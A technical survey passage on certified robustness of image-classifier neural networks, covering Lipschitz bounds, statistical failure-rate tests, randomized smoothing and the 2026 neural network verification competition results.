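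Networks trained without a Lipschitz bound were far from certifiable. After ordinary training, the average local bound was about 480 million. Adversarial training reduced it to 18,500. The adversarially trained network resisted attack on 70.8% of the images, compared with 64.8% for the ReLU network trained with the local bound, but its certified accuracy was zero. Even α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier, could not certify any of the images for a similar adversarially trained network.

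### Costs

Training with the local bound took about 70 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 images, or between 15 and 16 hours for 800 passes on one GPU. BCP took 26 seconds per pass, GloRo took 6.5, and Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation took 1,369.

A global bound is computed once for a finished network, but the local bound must be computed again for each image. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, power iteration took 137 iterations on average to converge. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the local bound only for the 13.8% of test images that needed it. The global bound had already certified 51.0%, and the other 35.2% were either misclassified or successfully attacked.

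The global bound alone certified about as many images on the new network as BCP did on its own network, but the new network had higher clean accuracy. Using the local bound at certification certified another 3.3% of the test images and left 10.5% neither certified nor successfully attacked.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network to have few undecided ReLUs and certified it with α,β-CROWN. This took about 150 GPU-hours and gave a certified accuracy of 51.1%. A network of the same architecture trained with the local bound reached 53.5%, and certifying the whole test set took seven minutes. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 70.1% compared with 57.4%.

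### Why a global bound can be enough

In the same year, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, argued that local bounds may be unnecessary if training keeps the global one small. Their GloRo networks have an extra output for "cannot certify". If class j has the highest logit yⱼ, the extra output is the largest value of

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

over the other classes i, where Kᵢ is a global Lipschitz bound for logit i. This is as high as a rival could climb relative to class j within the radius. If it exceeds yⱼ, the network declines to answer. Standard training then penalises "cannot certify" like any other wrong answer, which discourages steepness that the classification doesn't need.

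They also proved that, for any finite set of points that a classifier's local constants can certify, there is another classifier that gives the same answers and whose global constant certifies all of them. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each certified point is the centre of a ball of radius ε with a single class. Two points with different classes must therefore be more than 2ε apart.
2. Assign every possible input to the nearest certified point, and give it that point's class. Every certified point is then more than ε from the class boundary.
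3. Let the new classifier's margin be the distance to that boundary. This function has slope 1 everywhere, so its global constant is 1, and the margin at every certified point is more than ε.

At the input (0, 1) in the example network, the global constant certified a radius of only 0.75. If the margin equaled the distance to the class boundary, the certificate would reach the full 1.27. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) extends the idea from a finite set of points to whole decision boundaries. For any boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, some other function has the same boundary and a global constant that certifies it tightly.

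Neither result shows that training will find such a function. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that the computed bound may be much looser than the true global constant. The construction also requires the points to be known in advance, whereas a useful classifier must handle new images. But a global bound avoids separate calculations for each image, which take up memory and limit how many images a GPU can process at once.

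### Better global bounds

Two years later, a global method overtook the local one on the same CIFAR-10 architecture. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, start from the fact that ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The first half is linear, so the matrices on either side of it can be merged. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives the bound

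½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖,

which never exceeds the product of the norms, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖. For the network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two paths cancel in W₂W₁, so the first term is zero. The second is ½ × √2 × √2 = 1, the exact constant, where the product alone gives 2.

Fazlyab and colleagues also bound the difference between each pair of logits directly instead of multiplying one constant for the whole network by √2. On their CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the average constant from 23.4 to 11.3. Certified accuracy was 64.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.7% for the best local result, and 63.4% on MNIST, compared with 55.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 18.0%, below the 2021 method's 23.4%, although they describe the two as on par. They doubt that the 2021 method has any advantage over other local bounds that take similar computation, but they list making their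 own bound local as future work.

### Networks with a constant of 1

Most later methods build networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Every orthogonal matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so the product of the norms is 1 for any number of layers. This product is also a much tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant than usual, because an orthogonal matrix doesn't lengthen any direction more than another. Certifying an image then takes a single run of the network, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

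The difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal while the weights change. The Cayley layers in the table above compute an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted weights with a formula that requires a matrix inverse. Other methods use truncated series or repeated approximations, which can leave the norm slightly above 1 and invalidate the certificate. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid such approximations with the formula

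W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V is a tall matrix of unrestricted weights. This reflects the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so the length doesn't change. Their loss also puts less weight on images whose margin is already large. A network with a limited slope can't have large margins everywhere, and the aim is to use the available slope on images that still need it. They call the resulting network BRONet.

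In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) updated orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step moves a matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, and a correction after every pass through the data removes the accumulated error. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the length of every input only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. The shifts have no weights, and the orthogonal matrices mix the shifted channels. These simplifications let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

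The table gives certified accuracies at the 2021 radius of 36/255. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model, a type of AI image generator.

| Method | Bound | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial images | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local bound (2021) | Local | 60.7% | – | 23.4% | – |
| Pairwise bounds (2023) | Global | 64.2% | – | 18.0% | – |
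| BRONet (2025) | Global | 70.6% | 78.3% | 29.0% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | Global | 73.2% | 81.7% | 35.0% | 41.2% |

Global bounds account for only part of the rise since 2021, because the networks also grew. The 2021 CIFAR-10 network had about 2.2 million weights, while the LipNeXt networks in the two CIFAR-10 columns have 256 million and 512 million parameters. Artificial images also helped. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. The 2023 comparison is the fairest test of the bounds because it used the same architecture, but its loss function was also new.

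ImageNet had long been too difficult for Lipschitz methods. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) used a global bound and a deeper network to give the first guarantees of this kind on ImageNet without random sampling. BRONet later reached a certified accuracy of 40.7% with artificial images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without them, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate network for a radius of 1, about seven times the radius used for these results, and its certified accuracy was 22.4%.

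These methods don't yet carry over to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Brau and colleagues explain that a standard attention layer, which multiplies functions of its input together, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed replacements that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

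A Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 isn't always best for training. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, adjust the global constant after each pass through the data. They lower it if the network is more confident than its accuracy on held-out images justifies, and raise it if the network is less confident than that. Training under a different constant produces a different network, whereas rescaling the logits of a finished network would not change its certified radii, because the margins and the constant would change by the same factor.

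### Where local bounds remain in use

The leading methods for Lipschitz-based certified training now use global bounds, while most work on local bounds is about analyzing networks. Huan Zhang and Kolter, two of the 2021 authors, also worked with Shi on *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), which presents the CROWN-style method mentioned in the previous section. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) breaks the large semidefinite program for a local constant into a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of layers. Its bounds are close to the exact constant in small regions, but the paper leaves their use in robust training to future work.

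The 2021 ideas still have some influence on training. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) credits the clipped ReLU with tightening the local bound. It works with local constants for the ℓ∞ norm, whereas the networks in the table above are certified for ℓ2. Local bounds may also matter more for networks not designed to have a small global constant. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that for ResNet-110, a common image classifier with many layers, the product of the norms was impractically loose compared with local estimates. It calls for rigorous local bounds like those Yujia Huang and colleagues developed.

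## Allowing a small share of failures

Under the worst-case definition, one adversarial example makes a whole region "not robust", however rare such points are. In the example network, if each coordinate of (1, 0.5) can move by up to 0.76, the region reaches just past the class boundary, and the network assigns about 0.66% of it to class B. The network is therefore not locally robust there, and the result would be the same if the share were 50%.

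Pei Huang and colleagues consider it too strict to require no failures when judging reliability. A raindrop on the lens or a change of light can easily move an image outside the region that a verifier can prove safe. They cite a finding that more than 90% of the regions around ImageNet images were unsafe for a well-trained network at a radius of 2/255. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues argue that a perfectly robust network for a self-driving car is probably unattainable, and that proving its robustness would take too much computation. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough. Both groups therefore measure a failure rate, the probability that a random input from a stated distribution is misclassified.

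### What a sample without failures proves

If the failure rate is p or more, the chance that n independent random points all pass is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of n points without a failure therefore shows that the rate is below p with confidence

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1% and 99% confidence, 0.999ⁿ must be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.999, or about 4,603 points. n does not depend on the size of the network or the image, but it grows in proportion to 1/p. A limit of one in a million takes 4.6 million points, and one in a billion takes 4.6 billion.

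When some points fail, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For 99% confidence, t = 1% takes about 23,000 points and t = 0.1% takes 2.3 million. Statistical robustness certificates use this inequality to compare commercial networks under random noise and under semantic changes, such as rotations, which alter the whole picture in a meaningful way. The inequality is less suited to very rare failures, for which it needs far more points than the earlier calculation.

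### A test for the share of adversarial examples

Here q is the allowed share of failures, which Pei Huang and colleagues call ε. A region passes if the network gives the correct label on more than 1 − q of it, measured by volume, or by number of inputs if they are discrete. The user can also count several labels as correct, for example if mistaking a car for a truck would do no harm.

Deciding exactly whether the share of failures is small enough is PP-complete for discrete inputs. PP is the class of yes-or-no questions that some fast randomised algorithm answers correctly more than half the time, though perhaps only barely. The proof, like the hardness proof for Reluplex, turns a logical formula into a network. Here the network chooses one class if the input satisfies the formula and another if it doesn't. With q = 1/2, the region passes exactly when more than half of all true-or-false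 assignments satisfy the formula, and deciding whether they do is PP-complete. Every problem in NP is also in PP, so tolerating failures does not make the exact question easier in the worst case, but it does make sampling useful.

The test draws up to N random points from the region and passes the region if the share that fail is far enough below q. It stops early once the outcome is certain. The user limits the chance of passing a bad region and the chance of rejecting a good one. No sample can reliably distinguish a failure rate of q from one just below it, so the second limit applies only to regions whose rate is below q by at least a set gap. For q of 1% or more, the gap is half a percentage point.

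With both errors limited to 0.1%, the formulas give these sample sizes, shown with average running times from the experiments:

| Allowed share q | Largest sample | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 (s) | ResNet50 on ImageNet (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,991 | 3.3 | 46 |
| 1% | 891 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 11,829 | 4.1 | 63 |
| 20% | 38,379 | 12.9 | 228 |

The test relies on a normal approximation, which needs about nine expected failures, so small values of q require many points. At large values of q, the failure count varies more by chance, so resolving the half-point gap takes more points.

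The published error limits do not hold because the formulas use the variance of a single outcome, p(1 − p), instead of the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). For q = 1%, the test passes a region with up to seven failures in 891 points. A region with a failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 33% of the time, not 0.1%. To meet the 0.1% limit with 891 points, the test could pass only regions with no failures. The experiments still support a weaker limit, since seven failures in 891 points show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.2%.

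On a CIFAR-10 network with 7,154 neurons, the verifier ERAN usually proved ℓ∞ radii of less than 2 brightness steps out of 255. With q = 0.1%, 70% of the regions passed the sampling test at a radius of 18.49 steps. On ResNet18, more than 90% of the regions passed at 12.75 steps with q = 1%, but only 25% passed at 76.5 steps, even with q = 20%. ERAN took about 50 minutes per image on a ResNet18 network, compared with 3.3 seconds for the sampling test at q = 0.1%, but ERAN proves that a region contains no failures, while the sampling test allows a small share of them.

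Pei Huang and colleagues also used the test to look for defects that accuracy does not reveal. They trained five similar MNIST networks with accuracies between 98.4% and 99.0%. Leaving out the normalisation step cut the average ℓ2 radius that passed at q = 2% from 2,748 to 1,068, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255. Failure rates are also informative around misclassified images, where local robustness with the correct label is impossible by definition. For 4.2% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network RegNetX misclassified, the surrounding region passed at q = 1%, meaning that the network classified almost all nearby points correctly.

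### Probability bounds from a linear relaxation

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the failure rate without sampling. It starts from CROWN's linear lower bound on the margin. The margin is positive whenever this linear function is, so a lower bound on the probability that the function is positive also applies to the margin. An explicit formula gives such a bound for Gaussian noise or independent bounded noise.

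In the example network at radius 0.6, CROWN's linear function is roughly 0.29x1 + 1.71x2 + 0.004. It fails to prove robustness because it is negative in a small triangle at one corner, but that triangle takes up only 0.17% of the square. If the noise is uniform over the square, the network therefore chooses class A with a probability of at least 99.8% (the true probability is 100%).

Weng and colleagues required a probability of 99.99% and certified radii up to 78.9% larger than CROWN's worst-case radii on small networks and up to 32.8% larger on large ones, with negligible extra computation. An unlucky sample cannot invalidate such a bound, but any looseness in the linear relaxation makes the bound looser. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) returns to sampling to handle noise with any distribution.

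### Simulating rare failures

Plain sampling is wasteful when failures are rare, because almost every point only confirms that the network usually works. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which moves towards the failures in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random points and compute the smallest margin at each.
2. Find the level that the lowest tenth of these margins do not exceed. A random point falls this low with a probability of about 0.1.
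3. Keep only the points in that tenth and copy them until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that raises its margin above the level.
4. Find a new level from the lowest tenth of these points, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

Multiplying the shares from all the rounds gives the failure rate, so a rate of one in a billion takes about nine rounds. If the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the method stops and reports zero.

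Webb and colleagues tried this on Ehlers's 500 queries about colliding vehicles, of which 172 have counterexamples. Plain sampling with ten billion points per query found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Splitting found one for all 172, typically in 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. They also measured the robustness of an MNIST network during certified training at radii of up to 0.1. The training made the network more robust at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 its robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

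These estimates have no proven error bound. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) prove a bound for a variant that replaces a single point at a time, always the one farthest from failing. They calculate how many replacements the simulation must make without reaching a failure before the network passes. A simulation with two points needs 64 replacements to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰. Each replacement takes about 50 runs of the network, so the total is roughly 3,200 runs, compared with 46 billion for plain sampling. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻³⁰ takes only 167 replacements.

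The confidence level assumes that each replacement is an independent point, which is strictly true only after infinitely many random steps. If failures lie in an isolated region that the steps rarely reach, the real error could be larger. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, the same three researchers add gradients, which the earlier simulations did not use.

### From one region to many inputs

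The failure rates above describe the neighbourhood of one input. Another approach requires robustness throughout the region around each input, but allows a small share of inputs to fail. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues examine the distribution of maximal safe radii across correctly classified images. Their "robustness margin" is a radius rather than a difference between logits. If 5% of these images may fail, it is the radius within which the other 95% are locally robust.

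If a verifier proves a safe radius for each of 59 random images, the smallest radius is a rough but valid lower bound on the 5% robustness margin with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. To identify the more robust of two networks reliably, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed at least 200 images, or 100 if they assumed that the radii follow a log-normal distribution.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) takes the network's confidence into account. Its guarantee has the form "among inputs that the network classifies with at least this much confidence, fewer than 1% have an adversarial example within this radius." The guarantee holds for every combination of confidence and radius at once, which requires 989,534 images. For a single combination fixed in advance, about 46,000 images without a failure would give a comparable limit.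 The number of images required does not depend on the image size or the network, because the method records only the confidence and the radius for each image.

In 211 of 230 trials, held-out test images were consistent with the guarantee. Many of these trials measured the radius with an attack, which can overestimate it, so those guarantees concern what the attack can find. The sampled images also have to resemble the ones the network will meet. Blohm and colleagues prove that if the two distributions differ by Λ in total variation, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, the limit becomes

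(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ)

for the settings above. With Λ = 0 this is 1%. With Λ = 0.001 it is already 12%, and with Λ = 0.005 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding noise to validation images, and they suspect a mismatch of this kind behind many of the 19 inconsistent trials.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) allows some failures both around each input and across inputs. For every threshold, it plots the share of inputs whose local failure rate is below that threshold. The inputs come from a program that generates realistic examples of each class.

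### Attackers and sensor noise

An attacker can choose the worst input instead of sampling at random. In the example network at radius 0.76, 100 random points would miss class B about half the time, but an attacker can reach it by lowering x2 by the full 0.76. The gap is far wider with more inputs. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight a to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every value can change by up to r. An attacker can lower the margin by 3072ar. Uniform random changes mostly cancel, and their combined effect has a standard deviation of only 32ar. A margin that an attacker can just overcome is therefore 96 standard deviations away for random noise, so no feasible sample would contain a failure. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the failing inputs may be too rare for the method to find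 or may even have probability zero.

Sensor noise does not depend on the network's weights, so for a camera with no attacker in front of it, how often bad points occur matters much more than whether one exists among 10³⁰. This is a good argument for allowing a small share of failures, provided that the rate is low enough and the noise model is right. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a network processing 30 camera images a second would make more than 100 wrong decisions an hour. Uniform, independent noise is also a poor model of the raindrop that motivated Pei Huang and colleagues, because a drop alters many neighbouring pixels together and its effects need not cancel.

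A worst-case proof is the right guarantee when someone can choose the change to the input. Probability bounds and sampling tests suit random disturbances whose distribution engineers have measured, and rare-event simulation suits the same disturbances when the system will process billions of inputs. A robustness distribution built from worst-case proofs covers an attacker who can change only the images the system happens to receive, but not one who can also choose the image.

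Randomized smoothing turns a low failure rate under noise into protection against attackers, though for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and return the class that the network chooses most often. Suppose that it chooses class A with probability p. An attacker who moves the input by an ℓ2 distance r only shifts the centre of the noise, which can lower this probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Class A keeps its majority as long as

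r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With this method, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the guarantee is deterministic if p is known. In practice, p is estimated from a sample. If the network assigns all 4,603 noisy copies of an image to class A, p is above 99.9% with 99% confidence, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.55. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, and the original network may still have an adversarial example much closer to the image.

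## How large a network can be verified

Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of whether a neural network can be verified. In 2026, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On the same hardware, it left 77 of 200 properties undecided for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports both results.

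### What drives the cost

The number of undecided ReLUs usually matters more than the number of parameters. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates this effect by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. The example network shows why this makes verification harder. At the input (1, 0.5) with a radius of 0.5, z1 runs from 0.5 to 2.5, so its ReLU is always on and simply passes z1 along. Replace that ReLU's output with

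1.5 + ReLU(z1 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z1),

which also equals z1. Every output in the region stays the same, but there are now three undecided ReLUs instead of one. The best bound from Ehlers's triangles falls from 0.25 to 0. This is no longer positive, so a verifier has to split cases to prove the same fact about the same function. On the 120 Relusplitter problems, which include some original networks, the two best tools solved everything, but several others solved fewer than half.

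With k undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, but a branch-and-bound search rarely needs to check most of them. If a bound is positive after d splits, it settles all 2ᵏ⁻ᵈ patterns left in that branch, so with 300 undecided ReLUs, a branch proved after ten splits removes 2²⁹⁰ patterns. If every branch is proved within ten splits, the search computes at most 2,047 bounds, whatever k is. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases together, so each level of this search fits in one batch. But each further level can double the work, and a search that needed 30 splits on every branch would compute more than two billion bounds. A slightly looser bound can therefore turn a proof that takes seconds into one that is impractical to finish.

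A verifier can also split the input region, which works well only when there are few inputs. Halving the range of every input gives 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for five and about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. This is why some of the competition's largest networks could be verified. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 of its problems, and the proofs for the largest networks took about 7.5 seconds each.

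A larger radius widens every neuron's range and makes more ReLUs undecided. In the example network, both ReLUs are decided for radii up to 0.25, so the network is linear in that region and one bound gives the exact answer. Between 0.25 and 0.75 one ReLU is undecided, and beyond 0.75 both are. But past the true safe radius, the task becomes finding a counterexample, which is often easy. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with radii from 1 to 15, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 problems, 34 of them in under six seconds. No tool proved any of the other nine. The hardest problems tend to lie close to the safe radius, where the smallest margin is near zero and even a small error in the bound matters.

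Depth makes bounds looser because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimate. If every layer made the ranges 20% too wide, they would be about 6 times too wide after ten layers and more than 200 times too wide after thirty. Training can counteract this by keeping the weights small or the ReLUs decided. Training can even matter more than the radius, as the certified training results below show.

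### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. The rules allow each benchmark about six hours, such as six problems of an hour each or 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Teams could choose 64 processor cores with no GPU, or fewer cores with one of two GPUs. Ten of the thirteen tools used an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory.

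A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. There is no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark then gets a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 18 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. On SafeNLP, a set of 1,080 problems about text classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 but had 86 results marked incorrect, and the penalties reduced its score to zero.

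The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems:

| Place | Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems and also won the smaller second track. Vibecheck was new. A team at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and it combines most of the techniques described earlier, including linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

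SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, computes CROWN bounds and then stops, without using branch and bound. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, although it was entered in fewer benchmarks. Branch and bound therefore seems to contribute mainly to proofs. Some benchmarks no longer require it. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems on a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters.

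The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the benchmarks. The radii are ℓ∞ distances, and a dash means that the properties have no single radius or that the competition report does not list one.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Radius | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | – | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-input lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | – | 20 | 12 | 0 |
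| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | – | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CORA (fully connected classifiers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | – | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | – | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | – | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training | – | 3,072 or more | 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
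| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | – | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts don't measure how robust the networks are, because the organisers of a benchmark choose its problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out every image that plain CROWN could certify, so the 64% and 70% proved are shares of the harder images. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded, which explains why nobody refuted any of those problems. For certified training, they took 18 of the 60 problems from a group that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

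The tool ACT has the top score on the vision transformer benchmark, but this result needs caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The benchmark no longer included images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, as Ladner and colleagues warn about this benchmark in general. ACT also had ten results marked incorrect on other benchmarks. Until another tool confirms ACT's proofs, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

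### What has changed

The clearest progress is in speed on small networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested their tool Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, which every year's competition can use. Verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some problems never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the 45 networks. That property appears to make up the first 45 problems on the competition's list, and PyRAT proved each of them in under three seconds. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware.

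Network sizes have grown much less. VGG16, the largest network in 2026, entered the competition in 2022. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also dates from 2022, and the organisers have since dropped two of its four networks to simplify it. The range of properties has expanded. The version of the format introduced in 2026 can describe several networks at once, or several runs of the same network, which earlier versions couldn't.

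Certified accuracy at large radii has also risen slowly. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% in 2018. The best network in the 2026 certified-training benchmark, described there as state of the art, reaches 35.49%.

### Large networks, small regions and useful radii

"Verifying a large network" can mean that a tool runs on the network at all, that it proves something about a small region around a few inputs, or that it proves a useful radius for most test inputs. The VGG16 result is for a large network but covers only 18 problems, with perturbations ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved the first 15 in 9 to 26 seconds each, but the last three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 20 minutes. Only one other tool solved any of those three. The longer times probably reflect larger perturbations,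 and they suggest that α,β-CROWN could not have solved slightly harder problems within the limit. These results are proofs, unlike DLV's 2017 "safe" verdict on the same network, but they don't show what share of ordinary photographs VGG16 classifies robustly.

The networks behind the certified-training benchmark do have such a figure. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks to be easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

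| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

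Only the networks trained for 2/255, or two brightness steps, have proofs for most test images. At 8/255, a change that is still hard to see, about a third of the decisions are certified, and the network misclassifies more than 40% of unperturbed images. Verification timed out less often at 8/255, even though a larger radius makes any given network harder to verify. This is probably because training for 8/255 makes a network so much flatter that its bounds become tighter.

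The timeouts also leave some comparisons unresolved, such as whether the wide or the standard network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out were robust, its score would rise to 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. Across the six networks, 2,994 problems timed out after a total of about 830 hours of running time.

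The LipNeXt networks described earlier are much larger, with up to two billion parameters, but the method's certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet is for an ℓ2 distance of only 36/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. These networks also had to be built with a limited Lipschitz constant from the start, so their certificates don't apply to models already trained by ordinary means.

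### Why transformers are hard to bound

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's embedding. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of other tokens to get scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the average of the values with those weights. Each of these steps makes the network harder to verify.

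An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so a linear bound passes through it exactly. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If a query is 1 + x and a key is 1 − x, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, their product is 1 − x², which lies between 0.75 and 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each factor, 0.5 to 1.5, has to allow products from 0.25 to 2.25, a range eight times as wide. The averaging step causes the same problem because it multiplies attention weights by values.

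Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so each weight depends on all the scores. Suppose that three weights have ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3. The first token always gets the most attention, because the first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for the second. A verifier that drops the rule that the weights add up to 1 can't prove this, because the ranges alone allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

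Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, the result can vary tenfold. The competition's vision transformers avoid this problem by using batch normalisation, which multiplies by fixed numbers once training is over. They are also small, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The image-generation benchmark includes other vision transformers, but they have just five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region instead.

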